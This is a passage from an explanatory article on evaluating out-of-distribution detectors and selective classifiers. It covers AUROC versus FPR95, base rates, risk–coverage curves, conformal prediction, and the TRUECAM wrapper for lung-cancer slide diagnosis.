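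One of their text experiments also shows why the choice of question matters. They trained a model to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and treated SNLI, a different collection of sentence pairs, as unfamiliar. With the usual scores, over 95% of the SNLI pairs were accepted. But SNLI has the same three labels, so accepting its pairs is a failure only if the user wants to know where they came from. A user looking for mistakes would want to accept any pairs the model labels correctly.

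A score that measures something else can still be useful if it is correlated with what the user wants to know. Pearce and colleagues found that confidence often detects unrelated images well, and Li and colleagues themselves recommend pretraining on many classes. Their main conclusion, that methods should estimate the probability that an input comes from a different distribution, is harder to dismiss. By Bayes' rule, though, estimating this probability requires a guess about the other distribution, as computing a likelihood ratio does, and the test data should reflect the same guess.

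### Choosing the test data

For someone with a trained network, a reasonable procedure is as follows:

1. Decide whether a bad case is a wrong prediction or an unfamiliar input.
2. Set aside familiar examples that played no part in training.
3. Collect a near set of new classes that resemble the known ones, a far set of unrelated inputs, and a shifted set of known classes under new conditions.
4. Use separate data, preferably from other sources, for every choice about the score, such as its temperature or the layers it uses.
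5. Compute each candidate score on all the test sets, and report the results for each set separately.
6. Choose a threshold according to the cost of mistakes and of checking, then test it on data that no earlier step has used.

For a classifier of animals in a nature reserve, the near set could contain species missing from the training data, and the far set could contain people, vehicles and empty frames. The shifted set could contain known species photographed at night, in snow or with a new camera. Only the shifted set needs labels, because the classifier may be right about some of its images but is wrong about every image in the other two sets.

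Pooling the sets can hide a score's failure on one of them. If a score has an AUROC of 0.99 on 900 far images and 0.60 on 100 near ones, its AUROC on all 1,000 is 0.95. A user who mainly needs to detect unknown species would learn little from that figure.

Separate tuning data matter because a detector can learn the peculiarities of one unfamiliar dataset. This limits what we can conclude from the high AUROC of Lee and AlRegib's gradient detector.

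### AUROC and the false-positive rate

AUROC averages over all possible thresholds, including many that nobody would use. The false-positive rate at 95% acceptance (FPR95) uses a single threshold, set so that 95% of familiar inputs pass. It is the share of unfamiliar inputs that also pass, so lower is better.

Two scores can have the same AUROC but very different FPR95 values. Suppose score 1 perfectly separates 80% of unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones but cannot distinguish the other 20% from familiar ones. Its AUROC is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.90, and its FPR95 is 0.2 × 95% = 19%. Suppose score 2 is normally distributed for both familiar and unfamiliar inputs, with the same standard deviation. If its AUROC is also 0.90, its FPR95 is 43%.

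At 95% acceptance, score 1 is clearly better, but it would still miss almost all of the hard 20% at any reasonable threshold. FPR95 does not show whether the wrongly accepted inputs come from all kinds of unfamiliar data or only one. It also doesn't measure performance at other acceptance rates, and a service that can check only 1% of familiar inputs needs the false positive rate at 99% acceptance.

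The meaning of "false-positive rate" depends on which inputs count as positive. In FPR95, familiar inputs are positive, so a false positive is an unfamiliar input that the detector accepts. In other papers, including the one on lung cancer below, unfamiliar inputs are positive, so the false-positive rate is the share of familiar inputs that the detector rejects.

### How rare the bad cases are

Neither AUROC nor FPR95 depends on how common unfamiliar inputs are, but the usefulness of a warning does. Suppose a detector accepts 95% of familiar inputs and 20% of unfamiliar ones. If 100 of 10,000 inputs are unfamiliar, the detector flags 80 of them. It also flags 495 (5%) of the 9,900 familiar inputs, so only 80 of its 575 flags are right, or about one in seven.

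The same detector gives very different results when unfamiliar inputs are more or less common:

| Unfamiliar inputs among 10,000 | Flags | Correct flags | Share correct | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 4,250 | 4,000 | 94% | 1,000 |
| 1,000 | 1,250 | 800 | 64% | 200 |
| 100 | 575 | 80 | 14% | 20 |
| 10 | about 508 | 8 | 1.6% | 2 |

A test with equal numbers of familiar and unfamiliar inputs corresponds to the first row. If bad cases are as rare in practice as in the third row, six out of seven warnings are false, and people may start to ignore them. A user should therefore estimate how common bad cases are before deciding whether a detector is good enough, for example by inspecting a random sample of recent inputs.

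The threshold also depends on how important it is to catch an unfamiliar input compared with avoiding a check. Suppose a stricter rule for flagging would accept 99% of familiar inputs and 50% of unfamiliar ones. With 100 unfamiliar inputs among 10,000, it would raise 149 flags and miss 50 unfamiliar inputs, compared with 575 flags and 20 misses under the looser rule. The stricter rule saves 426 checks but adds 30 misses, so it is worthwhile only if avoiding about 14 checks matters more than preventing one miss.

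### Risk–coverage curves

In selective classification, the classifier makes a prediction only when its score passes a threshold, and otherwise someone else decides. Coverage is the share of inputs that get a prediction, and risk is the share of those predictions that are wrong. Moving the threshold from strict to lenient traces a risk–coverage curve. Some papers plot accuracy (one minus risk) instead.

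The three earlier classifiers with a test loss of about 0.20 have very different curves. A and B give the same confidence to every input, so their accuracy does not change as they answer fewer questions. C is certain about 71 of the 100 inputs and guesses on the rest:

| Coverage | Accuracy of A | Accuracy of B | Accuracy of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 71% | 95% | 96% | 100% |
| 85% | 95% | 96% | 92% |
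| 100% | 95% | 96% | 85.5% |

C is the best choice if people can take over a quarter of the cases, but the worst if they can take over only a tenth. The curves for B and C cross at about 77% coverage.

Averaging the accuracy over all levels of coverage gives 0.95 for A, 0.96 for B and 0.98 for C. This average hides the crossing, and it mixes a classifier's accuracy with how well its score detects mistakes. A classifier that is right 99% of the time but has a useless score would get 0.99, more than C. The AUROC for detecting mistakes, on the other hand, ignores how many mistakes there are. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) describes several attempts to fix such summaries, including one by Traub and colleagues that multiplies accuracy by coverage so that the few most confident predictions do not dominate. A user who knows how many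 cases people can check doesn't need a summary, and can compare the classifiers' risk at the corresponding coverage.

The curve also depends on which inputs are in the test set. A curve measured only on familiar images doesn't measure performance on unfamiliar ones, such as bicycles. If unfamiliar inputs will occur in use, the test set should include them in a realistic proportion, and every prediction on a new class should count as wrong.

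### How close a score comes to the ideal

Rabanser and Papernot compare the accuracy at each level of coverage with what a perfect score would achieve. A perfect score accepts every correct prediction before any wrong one. If the classifier is right on a share a of all inputs, its accuracy at coverage c would be

1 if c ≤ a, and a / c if c > a

A classifier that is right 90% of the time could therefore be right on every answer at 90% coverage, and on 94.7% of its answers at 95% coverage. The selective-classification gap is the distance between this ideal and the real curve. For classifier C at 85% coverage, the gap is 8 percentage points.

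They attribute the gap to five causes:

- The labels may be unpredictable from the input, as with a photograph that people dispute.
- The classifier may be wrong where a better one would be right.
- The score may rank some wrong predictions above right ones.
- A small test set makes both the threshold and the measured accuracy uncertain.
- Training may have stopped short of the best result, or the new data may come from another source.

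If C's 29 uncertain inputs are truly ambiguous, a better score could not close C's gap. If they have clear labels that a better network would predict, the user should improve the classifier rather than the score.

The five parts overlap and their sum is only an upper limit on the gap, so they do not break it down exactly. The formula for the second part also seems to contain a mistake. It compares the classifier's chance of being right with the probability of class 1, but it should use the best achievable chance of being right. If a classifier always answers "class 1" where that class has a probability of only 0.1, the published formula gives an error of zero. The explanation makes the intended quantity clear enough, and the practical advice does not depend on the formula.

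Temperature scaling does little to close the gap because it mainly rescales the scores. With two classes, it never changes which of two inputs has the higher confidence, but with more classes it occasionally does. Suppose there are three classes, and the top class's logit is higher than the other two by 1 and 20 on the first image, and by 1.8 and 1.8 on the second. At a temperature of 1, the confidences are 0.73 on the first image and 0.75 on the second. At a temperature of 2, they are 0.62 and 0.55, so the order reverses. This may help explain why earlier studies disagreed about whether calibration helps a classifier decide when to abstain.

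Rabanser and Papernot tested their account on synthetic data and on image and text benchmarks. Temperature scaling improved calibration but not the ranking. Methods that used the network's features or combined several models improved the ranking. They also found that a change in the source of the data adds errors that need to be handled separately.

### Does anything beat plain confidence?

No method was best on all the datasets in OpenOOD v1.5, a 2023 benchmark that tests many detectors under the same conditions on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and two versions of ImageNet, with separate near and far sets. The benchmark also includes a "full-spectrum" test, which counts shifted images of known classes as familiar. If dogs are a known class, for example, this test penalises a detector that rejects a sketch of a dog.

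*A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection in Image Classification* (Jaeger et al., 2023) compared scores by how well they detect wrong predictions, whether the cause was an ordinary mistake, a corrupted image or a new class. Softmax confidence was the best method overall. Li and colleagues also report that confidence remains highly competitive on newer benchmarks that separate new classes from other changes.

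These results make confidence a sensible baseline, but they do not show that it is good enough for a given use. A more elaborate score should beat confidence on the user's own near and shifted sets by more than results vary between repeated training runs.

### Conformal prediction

A threshold on confidence comes with no promise about future mistakes. Conformal prediction offers one, by replacing the single predicted class with a set of classes. The simplest version works as follows:

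1. Collect n labelled examples that the network has not trained on.
2. For each one, compute 1 minus the probability the network gave to the correct class. This is its nonconformity score.
3. Choose an acceptable error rate α. Sort the scores from low to high, and take the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Call it q.
4. For a new input, include every class whose probability is at least 1 − q.

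With 99 examples and α = 0.1, q is the 90th smallest score. If q is 0.70, the set contains every class with a probability of at least 0.30. If the network assigns a photograph probabilities of 0.48 for horse, 0.47 for dog and 0.05 for cat, the set is {horse, dog}. A set with several classes is a warning that a person should look at the image.

The set is guaranteed to contain the correct class with a probability of at least 1 − α. If the new example comes from the same source as the other 99, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the set contains the correct class. The guarantee holds for any network, however badly calibrated, because it depends only on the ranking.

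However, the guarantee holds only on average over inputs. The earlier network gave every scan a 0.9 probability of being healthy, although the true share was 98% in one hospital and 82% in the other. Always answering {healthy} would meet a 90% target overall, but it would be wrong for 18% of scans at the second hospital.

Set sizes also depend on the quality of the scores. *Softmax Is Not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* (Akhavan Attar, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues, 2026) compares two CIFAR-100 images that a network classified with confidences of 1.0 and 0.998. The network was right about the first image, but it ranked the correct class 27th for the second. The negative energies differed much more than the confidences, at 32.5 and 14.1. The paper's method therefore multiplies each nonconformity score by a factor that grows with the negative energy, so that inputs with lower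 negative energy get larger sets.

They tested this on CIFAR-100 with three existing nonconformity scores, called APS, RAPS and SAPS. All of them reached the target coverage with or without the change. These were the average numbers of classes in a set:

| Target coverage | APS | APS with energy | RAPS | RAPS with energy | SAPS | SAPS with energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3.17 | 3.16 | 3.13 | 3.13 | 2.87 | 2.87 |
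| 95% | 6.91 | 6.49 | 8.17 | 6.18 | 7.47 | 5.94 |
| 99% | 25.79 | 22.90 | 30.88 | 23.63 | 29.80 | 22.90 |

The energy made no difference at 90% but a clear difference at stricter targets. The table also shows that raising the guaranteed coverage from 90% to 99% makes the sets about eight times as large, and a list of 23 possible classes out of 100 is of little use to most people.

### Conformal prediction on data from elsewhere

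The guarantee fails if new inputs come from another source, because their scores are no longer equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking. If the network outputs the logits 8, 1 and 0 for the bicycle, the bicycle's set is {cat}, which looks like a confident and reliable answer.

In an example from Akhavan Attar and colleagues, an ImageNet classifier is given a brain scan, and their method produces a much larger prediction set than the standard method does. The larger set is a useful warning, but it can't contain the right label, because ImageNet has no class for brain scans. Their method also has the weaknesses of the energy score, which can make an input far from the training data look familiar.

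The guarantee of conformal prediction depends on where the inputs come from, so a user needs some way to detect unfamiliar inputs and exclude them before applying it.

### TRUECAM, a wrapper for lung-cancer slides

A recent medical system combines these ideas. *Nature Biomedical Engineering* published TRUECAM in June 2026. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing trust in non-small cell lung cancer diagnosis*, designed it to surround an existing classifier that distinguishes two kinds of lung cancer, adenocarcinoma and squamous cell carcinoma, on microscope slides. It has three main parts:

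1. A spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process (SNGP) limits how much the network's layers can distort distances between inputs. It also replaces the last layer with one whose uncertainty depends on the distance from the training data. The system uses this to reject slides outside its scope.
2. A filter removes ambiguous parts of each slide. Software cuts a slide into hundreds or thousands of tiles, and every training tile gets the diagnosis of its slide, even if it shows healthy tissue. Zhang and colleagues sorted the tiles into three clusters. Two consisted mostly of one cancer type each, and they discarded the mixed third cluster, which held two-thirds of the training tiles.
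3. Conformal prediction gives each patient a set with one or both cancer types. A set with both counts as an abstention, and a pathologist takes over.

The system was trained on part of a collection of 941 slides from The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA) and tested on the rest, as well as on 1,306 slides from another American programme. Its classifier was Inception-v3, a convolutional network. On the TCGA patients, the SNGP raised accuracy from 84.3% to 87.5%. Removing ambiguous tiles raised it by another 2.8%, while removing the same number of tiles at random lowered it.

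With a target coverage of 95%, the full system misdiagnosed fewer than 4 patients, compared with 14 for the original network, but it abstained on about 15. Part of the improvement comes from handing those cases to people. There are only two cancer types, so a set with both always contains the right answer for a lung-cancer patient, and a system could meet any coverage target by abstaining every time. The number of abstentions is therefore as important as the number of errors.

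Zhang and colleagues then mixed in an equal number of cases from outside the system's scope, such as slides of lung tissue without cancer. With no check for such slides, coverage fell from the intended 95% to 47.7%. Half of 95% is 47.5%, so this is very close to what we would expect if every set for an out-of-scope slide were wrong. The size of the drop therefore reflects the equal mixture they chose. If only 1% of slides were out of scope, coverage would be about 94% by the same reasoning, although each of those slides would still get a wrong diagnosis or an unhelpful set.

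The check for unfamiliar slides had an AUROC of 0.960. A threshold that caught 98% of the out-of-scope slides restored coverage to 93.1%, but it also flagged 13.1% of the suitable ones. If 100 of 10,000 slides were out of scope, this threshold would flag about 1,395 slides, 98 of them correctly. A hospital might accept that for a cancer diagnosis, but it should know that about 13 of every 14 flags would be false.

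Such figures depend heavily on the test, as an earlier version shows. In that preprint, *Implementing Trust in Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer Diagnosis* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the out-of-scope slides came from 631 patients with other cancers, mostly bladder cancer. Catching 99% of those slides meant rejecting 39% of the suitable ones.

TRUECAM uses a method called conformal risk control to handle out-of-scope slides that still get through. The method enlarges the prediction sets when more such slides are likely. This kept average coverage close to 95% for every mixture that Zhang and colleagues tried, but TRUECAM abstained more often. The method cannot put a correct cancer type in the set for a slide that shows neither type.

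The best score for rejecting slides also depended on the network. With Inception-v3, a score based on the class probabilities did better than the SNGP's uncertainty (0.960 against 0.910). With CONCH, a large model pretrained on pathology images and text, the SNGP's uncertainty did much better (0.993 against 0.854). A hospital that replaced the network but kept the old score could become much worse at picking out the slides to reject.

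Zhang and colleagues also tested TRUECAM on slides from a hospital in Hong Kong and on five other sets of cancer slides, one of them with 46 classes. On those five sets, TRUECAM with large pretrained models did better than the original classifier in 65 of 80 comparisons. They caution that a threshold chosen on test slides may not work as well on unexpected ones. They have not yet studied how pathologists would use or override the system, or how this would affect patients.
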